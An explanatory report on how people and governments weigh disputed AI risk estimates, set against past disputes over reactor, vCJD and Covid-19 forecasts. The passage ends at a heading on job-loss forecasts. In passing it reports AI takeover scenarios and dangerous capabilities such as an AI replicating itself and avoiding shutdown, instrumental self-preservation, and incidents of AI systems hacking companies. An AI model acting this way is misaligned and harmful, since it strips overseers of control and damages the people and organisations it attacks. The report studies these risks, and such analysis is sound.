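# How the public and policymakers respond to disputed estimates of AI risk

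## What an AI risk estimate is and how it can be used

An AI risk estimate is a published number for the likelihood or size of a harm from artificial intelligence (AI). Some estimates concern countable losses, such as lost jobs or stolen money. Others concern unprecedented disasters, up to human extinction. Researchers, executives and professional forecasters publish these estimates, and their numbers for the worst outcomes differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The public and governments must judge the estimates, usually without any way to check them.

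The best-known estimates are called p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably severe disaster. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* describes the term as shorthand for a best guess and says that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others mean the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. The estimates that Axios collected range from 99.99% (Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist) to the view of Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs, that doom is a lot less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Between them are Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, at 10–25% and Elon Musk at about 20%. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts it at 10–20%, but he also told CNN that anyone who gives such a figure "is really just making a wild guess".

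Hinton was unkindly describing a subjective probability, a number that expresses how strongly someone believes something. An insurer's figure for house fires is different because it comes from counting houses. Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and used to head safety at the US government's main AI agency, sees a high risk that AI systems take over within three years. According to Fakti.bg's *Paul Christiano*, he added that he has no quantitative model for calculating it. A subjective probability still has a meaning without such a model. Someone who says 10% should be about as surprised by the event as by drawing the one red ball out of ten. Over many short-range questions, an observer can check whether the things a person rated at 10% happen about one time in ten. People with a measured record of doing well on such checks are known as superforecasters, but no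 one's estimate of extinction can be scored this way.

Expert elicitation means collecting probabilities from specialists by survey, interview or structured discussion. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports one example, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's survey of May and June 2026, in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public answered the same precisely worded questions. Elicitation ensures that people answer the same question, and a median depends less on one person's temperament than a single estimate does. But elicitation adds no new facts about the world, and the median is still a subjective probability.

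The important thing is then the evidence base, meaning the data, tested models and past cases used to derive the estimate. The same survey covered questions with very different evidence bases. For cybercrime, respondents could start from losses reported to the FBI, which were $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly, and readers will be able to check those forecasts against the FBI's 2031 count. The panel also gave probabilities that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity, but for that question there are no past data to extrapolate from.

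### What has to match before two estimates can be compared

A reader can compare two estimates only after checking what outcome each one covers, over what period, under what condition, and whom the researchers asked. Simon Fraser University's *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, a chart that puts many people's estimates on one scale, includes a similar warning because the estimates use different time horizons, conditions and definitions of doom.

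People who disagree widely on one question about AI risk can give similar answers to another. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 exercise in which the Forecasting Research Institute brought together eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. When asked about a broader set of severe harms (a major fall in population, very low well-being or extinction) over the next thousand years, the groups gave medians of 40% and 30%. The second question changed both the outcome and the period, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the convergence.

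A single speaker may also give different numbers for outcomes that sound alike. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Christiano, speaking for himself, saw a one-in-three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nothing slowed down. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports his lower estimate, which is for AI using such power to take over. Neither figure is a probability of extinction. By takeover, Christiano means that AI systems determine what happens on Earth and humans can no longer stop them, and he says many people could die in the transition.

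The 2026 panel shows how estimates vary with the period and the condition, because the outcome and the respondents stayed the same. The outcome was a catastrophe, caused by AI, that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. If AI remains only a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert put the probability at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the figures become 1%, 5% and 10%. The highest figure is 125 times the lowest, and a journalist or a minister could quote any of them as what experts think.

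An estimate's conditions are the part most easily lost when people repeat it. Christiano's near-even odds of an AI takeover assume that humanity builds AI as fast as it can, and he hopes it will do better (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Headlines have little room for such conditions. Deccan Chronicle's headline about a different researcher, *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), gives a number and a date but no condition, and "risk to humanity" could mean extinction or something much less severe.

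For the 2023 exercise, researchers deliberately recruited people who disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in the effective altruism community had referred the worried experts, while nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters. The two medians therefore show how far apart the two camps are, not what AI researchers in general believe. The results of broader surveys also depend on who responds. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) contacted 1,090 people and received 111 responses. On a scale of 1 to 5, safety researchers' average agreement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Safety researchers made up only about a tenth of the sample, and a survey that reached more of them would have found more concern across the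 profession. Lay people are not always more worried than experts. On the 2026 panel, the public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%.

### Converting an estimate into a yearly risk

Differences in period are the easiest to correct, because arithmetic will do it. Suppose the risk is the same every year and call it r. The chance of getting through one year is 1 − r, and through n years (1 − r)ⁿ, so the chance of disaster within n years is

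P = 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, which gives r = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n).

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the risk at more than 10% over ten years, as reported in CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. A 10% chance over ten years is equivalent to a constant yearly risk of 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05%. A hypothetical forecast of 15% over thirty years looks more alarming, but its yearly risk is about 0.54%, roughly half as much.

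Small changes in wording also matter. *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the period for Hubinger's 10% estimate as "this decade" in its summary and "within the next decade" in its body. September 2026 to the end of 2030 is a little over four years, and spreading the same 10% over that period instead of ten years more than doubles the yearly risk.

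| Stated estimate | Constant yearly risk | Same risk over ten years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15% over thirty years | 0.54% | 5.3% |
| 10% over ten years | 1.05% | 10% |
| 10% by the end of 2030 | 2.4% | 22% |

Assuming a constant annual rate makes it possible to convert a risk estimate from one period to another, but few forecasters would say the risk will actually stay constant. When someone gives figures for two periods, the same formula shows how they expect the risk to change. For example, a forecaster might give a risk of 4% for the next year and 15% for the next three years. A constant annual risk of 4% would give 1 − 0.96³, or about 11.5%, over three years. To reach 15%, the risk in the second and third years must average about 5.9% a year, so this forecaster expects the annual risk to rise.

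Christiano's published figures follow the same pattern but rise more steeply. EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026) reports a 10% chance of a takeover within one year and a near 50% chance within three if the companies fail to take proactive steps. A constant annual risk of 10% would give 27% over three years. To reach 50%, the risk must be about 25% in each of the later two years, which fits his expectation that AI will soon speed up AI research. However, EconoTimes attaches the condition about company action to the three-year figure. If the condition does not also apply to the one-year figure, the two figures cannot be combined in this calculation.

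Expected annual risk can also fall over time. If progress is slow, the panel's medians imply a risk of roughly 0.02% a year until 2030, 0.05% a year from then to 2050, and 0.02% a year for the rest of the century. These figures are rough because the medians were taken separately for each question and together may not match any one person's view.

### What makes an estimate contested

An estimate is contested when qualified people keep giving very different numbers for the same outcome, period and condition, and there is too little evidence to show who is closer to the truth. By contrast, a disagreement between two forecasters about tomorrow's rain doesn't last, because the next day's weather will settle it.

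The 2023 exercise tested whether long discussion could make up for the missing evidence. Over eight weeks, participants read background material, argued online and by video call, and looked for "cruxes", questions due to be answered by 2030 that would most change their minds about the risk by 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant 31. The sceptics' estimate of the risk moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the worried group's from 25% to 20%, and many participants did not attribute even these small changes to the arguments. One of the best cruxes they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI had developed dangerous capabilities, such as replicating itself and avoiding shutdown. Answering it was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans in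 more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, but they disagreed about what this would lead to. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, and the worried group's was 2045.

Field offers a simpler explanation, that sceptics are unfamiliar with the literature. In that survey, 63% of respondents had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. Those who knew the concept were less inclined to call the risks overstated. The correlation is weak (−0.23), and causation may run the other way, since people who already worry have more reason to read the literature. Unfamiliarity may account for some of the scepticism among working machine-learning researchers, but it poorly explains the scepticism of people who had spent 80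 hours on the subject and could summarise their opponents' arguments well.

Contested estimates reach the public in two forms. Conflict is two sources giving different numbers, such as 20% and 0.12%. Imprecision is one source giving a range. Geoffrey Irving, former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, used to answer "10–90%", because he felt unable to place himself more exactly within it. He later decided that the honest course was to state the middle. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, a Russian-language news report, quotes this reasoning in full but puts only "approximately 50%" in the summary at the top, where a reader would take it for a far firmer judgement than Irving claims. (Some methods keep the range on purpose, for instance by stating belief and plausibility, a lower and an upper bound on how far the evidence supports a claim.)

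People react differently to a range than to conflicting estimates. In three studies, *Conflict aversion* (Smithson, 1999) found that people generally prefer two vague sources that agree to two equally believable sources that contradict each other, even when the information amounts to the same. They also find the contradicting sources less credible. When the outcome was a bad one, however, preferences split almost evenly, so the loss of credibility is probably the finding that applies to AI risk. In experiments with money, *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* found that participants treated conflict just like a range when they weighed an uncertain prize against a small certain one. They overwhelmingly avoided conflict only when they had to choose between a conflicting lottery and an equivalent vague one. If that holds outside the laboratory, a newspaper reader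 who sees 0.12% and 20% in one article may conclude that the answer is somewhere in between, while an official who can choose between experts who disagree and a panel that gives a range will choose the panel.

### How officials use research

A number can reach a government and still decide nothing. Carol Weiss, who studied how the US government used social research, argued in 1977 that officials turn to research mainly to orient themselves to problems, and less to find solutions, a point that Conaway, in *Carrie Conaway recommends “Research for policy’s sake”*, calls likely far truer of practice than the usual picture of a policymaker who reads a report and acts on it. In 1979 Weiss distinguished seven models of research use. Three broader types cover most of that ground, and each has a plausible counterpart in AI policy:

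- Instrumental use: the number decides a policy. A regulator blocks the release of a model because an expert panel's probability of disaster exceeds a limit fixed in advance.
- Conceptual use, which Weiss called enlightenment: the number changes how officials see a problem. A legislator who had filed AI under privacy and jobs begins to treat it as a matter of national security.
- Symbolic use: someone cites the number for a position already held. A senator who has long wanted a moratorium quotes "10%" in a speech.

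A review by the National Academies also describes a conceptual role alongside the instrumental one. Weiss thought direct use was rare, and AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* lists the conditions she believed must all be met for it to happen. There has to be a well-defined decision, officials with the authority to make it, and an issue that depends at least partly on information. The findings have to be clear-cut and firmly supported, arrive while the officials are still deliberating, and not run counter to strong political interests. A p(doom) is, almost by definition, not firmly supported. Weiss was writing about social science, not guesses at unprecedented events, but the list gives reason to expect that AI risk estimates will mostly be used conceptually and symbolically. She also warned that conceptual use spreads wrong generalisations as easily as right ones and can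 let sensational findings crowd out important ones.

### Separating the effect of a number from the effect of an event

Estimates tend to appear alongside other news. Hubinger published his figure the day after a colleague, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a public warning. CBS News reported both alongside other events of that summer: an OpenAI model under test had hacked the company Hugging Face, Anthropic and Meta had admitted to hacks by their own systems, and more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. If concern rose afterwards, researchers could not tell from polls taken before and after which of these had raised it.

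An experiment would be the convincing test of whether a risk estimate changes public opinion. Researchers would randomly assign people to read the same account with the number or without it, or with 1% in place of 10%, and compare how their answers change. Since everyone in the study has lived through the same events, any difference between the groups must come from the number. Separate questions about worry and salience (how high AI ranks among the things a person attends to) would also help, because someone can become more worried about AI without giving it more attention.

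Field's survey comes close to this design. Respondents read one of four randomly assigned passages and rated nine statements before and after. Three passages warned about technology in different styles, and the fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither extinction nor human-level AI. Opinion moved slightly towards concern, but too little to establish an effect. Only 87 people remained by that stage, about 22 per passage, so the survey could have detected only a large effect. The passages also differed in author, tone and argument, so the experiment could not have isolated the effect of a number even if it had found one.

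Governments are hard to study with random assignment. The usable standard is the definition of instrumental use in Landry's *Climbing the Ladder*, which is decisions that users would not have made otherwise. Evidence for that would be a draft that changed after the estimate came out, a document that gives the estimate as a reason, or, best of all, a rule whose content depends on the value, so that a figure ten times smaller would have produced a different rule. A quotation in a speech is weak evidence, because symbolic use produces the same quotation. Closeness in time is weaker still. On June 12, 2026, two days after the Forecasting Research Institute had closed its survey, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute had not yet published the panel's forecasts, so they cannot have been the cause, but anyone who had only the two dates might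 have inferred a connection. Conceptual use is the hardest to establish, because it appears slowly, in which committee takes charge of a subject or how officials discuss it, and by then many other things have happened.

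## What earlier disputes over risk numbers showed

### Reactor accidents, 1957 to 1979

American regulators wanted a probability for a reactor disaster from the 1950s, but for twenty years nobody could give them a credible one. In 1957 researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a worst-case accident would kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of property damage. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, polled experts and called the probability "exceedingly low", while admitting that no one would ever know it exactly. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), a history published by the US nuclear regulator, reports that some experts refused to name a figure because that would lend credence to the idea that there could be one. The AEC tried again in the mid-1960s. One method gave odds of no worse than one major accident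 in 500 years of operation, and another gave odds between one in a hundred million and one in ten quadrillion. AEC staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency did not publish them.

*The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes the mixed motives behind the next attempt. When Senator Mike Gravel asked to see the unpublished work, the AEC offered him a new study instead. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead the study. Stephen Hanauer, the adviser who planned the work with Rasmussen, wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?" James Ramey, one of the commissioners, was drawn to its public relations value and added a section comparing reactors with cars, aeroplanes and other familiar dangers. Saul Levine, who ran the study day to day, wanted a tool that would help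 regulators find weak points.

Rasmussen's team calculated the probability of a core melting by combining the probabilities of smaller failures. An event tree starts with one failure, such as a broken cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether that system works. A fault tree traces the failure of each safety system to pumps, valves and operators, for which the team had failure rates. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the chance of that accident, and adding the results for all the branches that end in a melted core gives the total.

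Multiplying failure probabilities is only valid if the failures are independent. Suppose a pump fails one time in a hundred. Two independent pumps will both fail one time in 10,000. But if a tenth of the failures come from a maintenance mistake that disables both pumps at once, the pair fails about one time in a thousand, ten times as often. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and its rate is hard to estimate if it has never happened.

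The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400, estimated the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. For the hundred reactors expected by about 1980, that came to one chance in 200 each year, though Rasmussen's team thought the most likely melt would kill nobody. The executive summary compared reactor accidents with more familiar risks. It put the annual chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion for someone living near a reactor, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles and one in two million for lightning. It estimated the chance of a reactor accident killing a thousand or more people at one in a million a year for all hundred plants together, about the same as the chance of a meteor doing so.

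The graphs behind these comparisons counted only deaths soon after an accident. The team also expected that a severe accident, with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor per year, would cause about 170 extra cancers a year, mostly over a few decades, or several thousand in total. These estimates appeared in a separate table, next to the 17,000 cancers a year that the exposed population would get anyway.

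The operating record was too short to check the main number. Commercial reactors of this type had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. If the true rate is r per reactor-year, the chance of no melts in that time is about e^(−200r), which falls to 5% when r is 0.015. The record therefore made rates above about one in 67 per reactor-year implausible. The team's figure was 300 times lower than that, and only the trees and the component data supported the lower figure. Yet the executive summary gave the uncertainty in the probabilities as only a factor of five in either direction.

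Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee overseeing nuclear policy, objected to how people were using the study, which they had cited to help pass a law limiting what companies must pay after a nuclear accident. In 1977 he asked the commission for a new summary. It instead offered a technical review by seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis.

Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether Rasmussen's probabilities were too high or too low. They were certain that the error ranges were "greatly understated", but could not say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common-cause failures. Some of the faults would make reactors look too safe. For example, they were unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and human mistakes added as little to the risk as the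 study claimed. Others, such as the failure to allow for operators who improvise in an emergency, would make reactors look too dangerous. They still thought the method was sound and wanted the regulator to use it more. One of the seven members, Frank von Hippel, doubted that it could ever show with high confidence that meltdowns were much rarer than experience alone had established. The panel recommended stating the limits of knowledge where data were inadequate, "without pressure to quantify" anything except bounds.

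The commission accepted the findings in January 1979. It withdrew any past endorsement of the executive summary and said the estimate of overall accident risk was unreliable, but supported wider use of the method. Chilk (1979), in *Staff Actions Regarding Risk Assessment Review Group Report*, passed on an instruction to staff to distribute the study only with the panel's review and the new policy statement attached.

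The commission also looked for decisions that had relied on the number, which governments rarely do. Harold Denton, head of reactor regulation, surveyed the staff in late 1978, and a commission lawyer, Stephen Lewis (1979), later sent the results to an appeal board. Denton found many documents that mentioned the study but only a few in which it had played a substantive part, and just three that needed reconsideration. In one of those three, an example of instrumental use, staff had used the core-melt probability as a benchmark when they proposed a safety target for reactors that fail to shut down on demand. Denton also found that most correspondence did not properly qualify the uncertainties, and he asked whether staff had used the results to allay technical concerns improperly. If they had, the number was used to reassure people more than his count of decisions suggests.

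Newspapers treated the withdrawal as a verdict on the whole study. According to Bartel, the Washington Post reported in its headline that the regulator called the 1975 report unreliable, and the New York Times announced that the agency had revoked its support. Science News ran an even blunter headline, *Reactor-Safety Study Discredited by NRC* (1979). None of these headlines conveyed that the reviewers had praised the method or that they thought the risk might be lower than stated.

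On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, broadcast a few days after the withdrawal, Jim Lehrer misstated Rasmussen's main finding. He said a serious accident was about as likely as a meteor hitting a city, once in a million years. That comparison applied only to accidents that killed at least a thousand people. The study's figure for a core melt somewhere among a hundred plants was 5,000 times higher. The program did distinguish between reactors being less safe and their safety being less certain. When Robert MacNeil asked Harold Lewis whether reactors were less safe than people had thought, Lewis said no, but that "we're not as clear" about their safety as before. The other guests mostly interpreted the withdrawal in ways that suited them. John Taylor of Westinghouse, which supplied reactors, did not think the commission had pulled away its endorsement, while Henry Kendall of the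 Union of Concerned Scientists thought the industry's claim of proven safety had been demolished.

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the withdrawal, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. American reactors had run for at most about 250 reactor-years since the study came out, so the study's rate gave roughly a 1% chance of a melt in that time. One accident is weak evidence about a rate, and Rasmussen's team had not analysed this reactor's design. Still, the accident fit the wide error range that the panel wanted better than the narrow one. The study was more accurate about causes. The team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as large contributors to the risk, and both were part of the accident. The containment also held, as the team had expected, and little radiation reached the public.

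Specialists went on arguing about the error range. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* judged the study's average risk most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. *WASH-1400* (1981), a paper in *Nuclear Technology*, reports an industry institute's conclusion that the bounds were perhaps understated, though not necessarily greatly. A larger official study in 1990, with 15 more years of data, gave similar results and found plants somewhat safer. The method's reputation recovered, and Wellock considers the original study the founding document of modern reactor regulation. But the study did not do what the AEC's leaders had hoped, because public support for nuclear power fell throughout the 1970s. The withdrawal and the accident came too close together for anyone to separate their effects on public opinion.

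### Deaths from mad cow disease, 1996 to 2025

In March 1996 the British government announced that a fatal brain disease in people, variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), was probably linked to beef from cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. Forecasters had only a few deaths to work from, and they did not know how many people were infected or how long the disease took to appear.

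Different combinations of those unknowns can fit the same death count. Suppose 100 people have died so far. That fits 1,000 infections if a tenth of them have had time to cause disease, and 100,000 if only one in a thousand has. In the second case most of the deaths are still to come, unless the disease is so slow that people die of something else first. An honest range therefore had to be enormous. Ingham (2003) recalled for Agence France-Presse that in 2000 the published range for the final toll ran from several dozen to 136,000. In November of that year, *British government warns variant CJD deaths may rise to 250,000* (Hyland, 2000) reported that ministers were working with a still higher worst case, equal to one Briton in 250. The article appeared on the World Socialist Web Site, a partisan outlet, and its headline used the worst case.

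The farming press also led with the upper bound. FWi's *CJD from sheep could kill thousands* opened with up to 150,000 deaths if BSE turned up in the national sheep flock, though the study's range was 110 to 150,000. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, who led the research, explained that his team had not tried to estimate how likely it was that BSE had entered the flock. The opening sentence kept the "if", but a reader could easily mistake the conditional estimate for a forecast. In Infection Control Today's *New Study `Optimistically' Estimates vCJD Death Toll*, the quotation marks in the headline cast doubt on the lower of two rival estimates. Epidemiologists at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine expected about 100 deaths a year and a few thousand at most, which the group behind the rival figure of 136,000 called too optimistic. A handful of articles cannot show how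 the press as a whole behaved, but these framed their coverage around the larger number.

Then the data came in. Ghani, Donnelly and colleagues, in *Updated projections of future vCJD deaths in the UK*, published in 2003, fitted a model to the 121 deaths recorded by the end of 2002. The model combined people's likely exposure to infected cattle, their susceptibility by age and a flexible curve for the incubation period. The upper limit for future cases, which the group expected the true number to stay under with about 97.5% probability, had collapsed in two years:

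| Data up to the end of | Deaths in that year | Upper limit for future cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 28 | about 50,000 |
| 2001 | 20 | about 7,000 |
| 2002 | 17 | 540 |

Ghani and colleagues attributed the last two steps solely to the falling number of cases and the stable ages of the victims. If a huge number of people were incubating the disease slowly, deaths should still have been rising, so each year of decline ruled out more of the combinations that predicted many deaths. Their best estimate was now 40 future deaths.

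A survey of 8,318 stored tissue samples, mostly from removed appendixes, had found one with signs of infection, which was more than the death count implied. Fitting the model to both the survey and the death count raised the best estimate to 100 and the upper limit to 2,600. The forecasts covered only the 40% of the population with the genetic type found in every patient tested so far. The researchers gave no estimate for everyone else because there were no cases to fit.

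In 2003, reporters led with the low figures. Ingham began with "As few as 40 people", which presented a best estimate as a minimum (the model's lower limit was 9). Times Higher Education gave a range of 40 to 100 future deaths, which joined the two best estimates and left out the limits around each. Reporters had favoured the top of the range in 2000 and now favoured the middle. Both choices make sense as news, since each was the more surprising part of the latest study, but neither showed readers how much remained unknown.

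The eventual toll was close to the forecasts made once deaths were falling. A later model in *Epidemiological evidence of higher susceptibility to vCJD in the young* predicted 172 cases in total. Roberts, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating future variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease cases in the UK*, count 178 British cases, with none since 2016. The 136,000 figure was more than 750 times too high as a prediction. It was not wrong as an upper bound, because 178 lies inside the range published in 2000, but it was almost useless for judging what to expect.

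More data did not make every later forecast better. In *Uncertainty in the Tail of the Variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease Epidemic*, Garske and Ghani (2010) accounted for infection through blood transfusions and later cases in people with other genetic types. They predicted a peak of about 11 cases a year (range 1 to 65). Roberts and colleagues report a 2010 forecast of 390 future cases (range 84 to 3,000) and explain that the high end assumed many silent carriers who spread the disease. The second wave has not appeared. Roberts and colleagues' own model gives an average of 2.7 further cases and a 48% chance of none. The average rises to 6.6 under a different assumption about long incubation periods, so estimates of the remaining cases still depend on something nobody has observed.

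Judging by the dates, the high numbers did not prompt the precautions that kept the toll down. Restrictions on which cattle tissues could enter food began in 1989, before there were any human cases, and Britain started filtering white cells out of donated blood in 1999, a year before the 136,000 figure. No policy after 2000 could have saved people already infected by beef, because the disease had no cure. The forecasts may have done more to keep precautions in place. Roberts and colleagues suggest that officials now revisit some of them, such as single-use surgical instruments, because the projected risk is low. They say the gap between the suspected number of carriers and the number of patients may have led to disproportionate measures.

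### Covid-19 in March 2020

In the Covid-19 pandemic, the British government had to act within days. On 16 March 2020, Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College published Report 9, which estimated that about 510,000 people would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if governments did nothing and nobody changed their behaviour. The group assumed that about 0.9% of infected people would die and that each case would infect 2.4 others on average, based on data from early outbreaks, mainly in China.

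The group's estimate of deaths under mitigation mattered more to the decision than the famous 510,000 figure. Mitigation meant slowing the epidemic by isolating cases and shielding the elderly. Even with these measures, the group expected around 250,000 deaths and demand for intensive-care beds about eight times what hospitals could supply. It concluded that only suppression, meaning measures strict enough to make the epidemic shrink, was viable. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, asked people to avoid non-essential contact on the day the report came out and announced a lockdown a week later, on 23 March.

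A rival model from Sunetra Gupta's group at the University of Oxford reached the public on 24 March, through a Financial Times report that the virus might already have infected half the British population. This was the day after the announcement, so the model could not have influenced the decision. The Oxford researchers had shown that the first deaths in Britain and Italy were consistent with very different epidemics. The disease could have infected few people and killed a large share of them, or it could have spread widely and killed very few, in which case much of the danger had passed. The vCJD estimates had been uncertain for a similar reason, though there the unknown was the incubation period rather than the fatality rate. The group did not claim to know which account was true, and it called for antibody surveys to find out. Newspapers nonetheless presented the two models as a contest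 between Oxford and Imperial.

Antibody surveys settled most of the dispute within months. In Spain, researchers tested more than 60,000 people in the spring and found antibodies in about 5%. In England, a study of about 100,000 adults in June and July found antibodies in 6% and estimated a fatality rate of about 0.9%, close to Imperial's assumption. Antibodies fade, and some infected people never have detectable levels, but that could hardly explain the difference between 6% and half the population.

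The surveys confirmed one of Imperial's inputs but could not test its estimate of 510,000 deaths, because that estimate assumed Britain would take no measures against the virus. The country's Covid deaths eventually passed 200,000 with lockdowns and vaccines. Critics who treated the two figures as a forecast and its result were comparing deaths under different conditions.

Of the three cases, Report 9 is the best candidate for instrumental use. If its estimate of demand for intensive care had been ten times smaller, mitigation would have fitted within hospital capacity and the argument for suppression would have lost its main support. But the timing makes the report's influence less clear. The researchers had been advising the government for weeks, and they had raised their estimates of hospital demand after seeing what was happening in Italy and in the first British cases. Italy was already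 in lockdown, France followed on 17 March, and even without the model, ministers would have seen full Italian hospitals on television.

### What experiments found about conflict, ranges and trust

Historical cases cannot separate the effect of a risk estimate from the effects of its circumstances, so experiments provide clearer evidence, although most have used more modest risks. In 1997 the economist W. Kip Viscusi reported a survey in which people judged environmental hazards after reading assessments that disagreed. He found that they gave the higher assessment more weight than a neutral average would, and he called the resulting decisions alarmist.

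When two estimates are very far apart, the higher one dominates their average even without this bias. A reader who gives equal weight to the 0.12% and 20% from the 2023 exercise on AI ends up at about 10%, which is half the worried group's figure and 84 times the sceptics'. Giving the higher number 60% of the weight raises the result only to 12%. A geometric mean would give 1.5%, but there is little reason to think newspaper readers average that way. If Viscusi's finding carries over, people who see both numbers will end up much closer to the worried group, mostly because of the averaging rather than the bias. But they may dismiss one source altogether, which his account of weighting does not cover.

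In Smithson's 1999 experiments, people found sources that contradicted each other less credible than vague ones that agreed. Laure Cabantous tested the same distinction in 2007 by asking 78 French actuaries what premium they would charge for risks whose probability was known precisely, lay within a range, or was disputed by experts. They charged more for the range than for the precise figure, and the most when experts disagreed. Actuaries are used to working with thin data, so inexperience is unlikely to explain the result.

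A later study of American insurers (Cabantous et al., 2011) only partly repeated the result. The insurers again charged extra when the probability was uncertain. They charged more for conflicting estimates than for a range when the hazard was a flood or hurricane, but less when it was a fire. In the lottery experiments on divergent attitudes, people avoided conflicting estimates mainly when they could choose a range instead. Conflict aversion is therefore real but depends on the hazard and the alternative. A minister offered only conflicting estimates may treat them much like a wide range, while an insurer who can decline the business may do so.

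Giving a range with a number seems to do little harm to trust. In 2020 Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 participants, one of them run on the BBC News website. Participants read figures on subjects such as unemployment, immigration and global warming, either alone, with a numerical range, or with a verbal statement that the figure was uncertain. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. One of the five experiments was a preregistered replication with a national sample, which makes the result more reliable than most in this field.

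Most of these figures had good data behind them, however. Readers take a narrow range around an unemployment rate as a sign that the statisticians are competent, but a range of 10–90% for a catastrophe suggests almost the opposite. Claudia Schneider and colleagues tested something closer to the second case in two trials with 2,140 Americans, published in 2021. Participants saw a graphic on how well eye protection prevents Covid-19. Those who also read that the quality of the evidence was "low" trusted the information less than those who read nothing about quality, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Calling the evidence "high" quality made no significant difference. People apparently assume that a published number has decent evidence behind it unless told otherwise.

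Gustafson and Rice's 2020 review of experiments helps reconcile these results by separating kinds of uncertainty that other writers had lumped together. When scientists expressed uncertainty technically, as an error range or probability, the effects on the audience were usually neutral or positive. Disagreement among experts usually had negative effects, and admissions of gaps in knowledge had mixed effects. The outcomes included trust, belief and intentions, so the review does not yield a single effect size, and a negative effect could mean less trust in the scientists or less belief in the risk.

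These findings suggest that people's trust in a number with little data behind it depends on how they encounter it. A single figure without caveats should keep most of its credibility, however weak its basis. Giving a range should reduce trust only slightly, though nobody has shown that this holds for ranges as wide as those for AI risk. Admitting that there is hardly any evidence should reduce trust somewhat more, and a public contradiction by another expert would probably reduce it the most. Researchers who want the public to believe them therefore have an incentive to leave out the most important fact about such an estimate, which is how little evidence supports it. It is unclear from these findings whether lower trust also means less worry, because a reader can distrust both camps and still remember the larger number. A later section covers experiments with AI messages that test this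 more directly.

In the historical cases, new evidence mattered more than how the estimates were presented, but none of the experiments lasted long enough for such evidence to arrive. Three years of death counts brought the vCJD forecasts down from tens of thousands of deaths to hundreds, and a few months of blood tests ruled out the idea that half of Britain had already caught Covid-19. The reactor dispute lasted longer because meltdowns are so rare, but engineers could test pumps and valves in the meantime. No yearly count would change an estimate of a 10% chance of human extinction from AI, and the components of the argument for it are also disputed. Such estimates will probably stay contested for much longer than the earlier ones did, and people will probably still be able to quote the highest of them.

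## Job-loss forecasts since 2013: a dispute that data can test

People have argued about job-loss forecasts since 2013 and settled little, although these should be the easiest AI risk estimates to check, since governments count jobs every month. The dispute has lasted partly because the best-known number was not a forecast, and later forecasts had vague wording or deadlines several years away.

### How the same scores produced 47% and 9%

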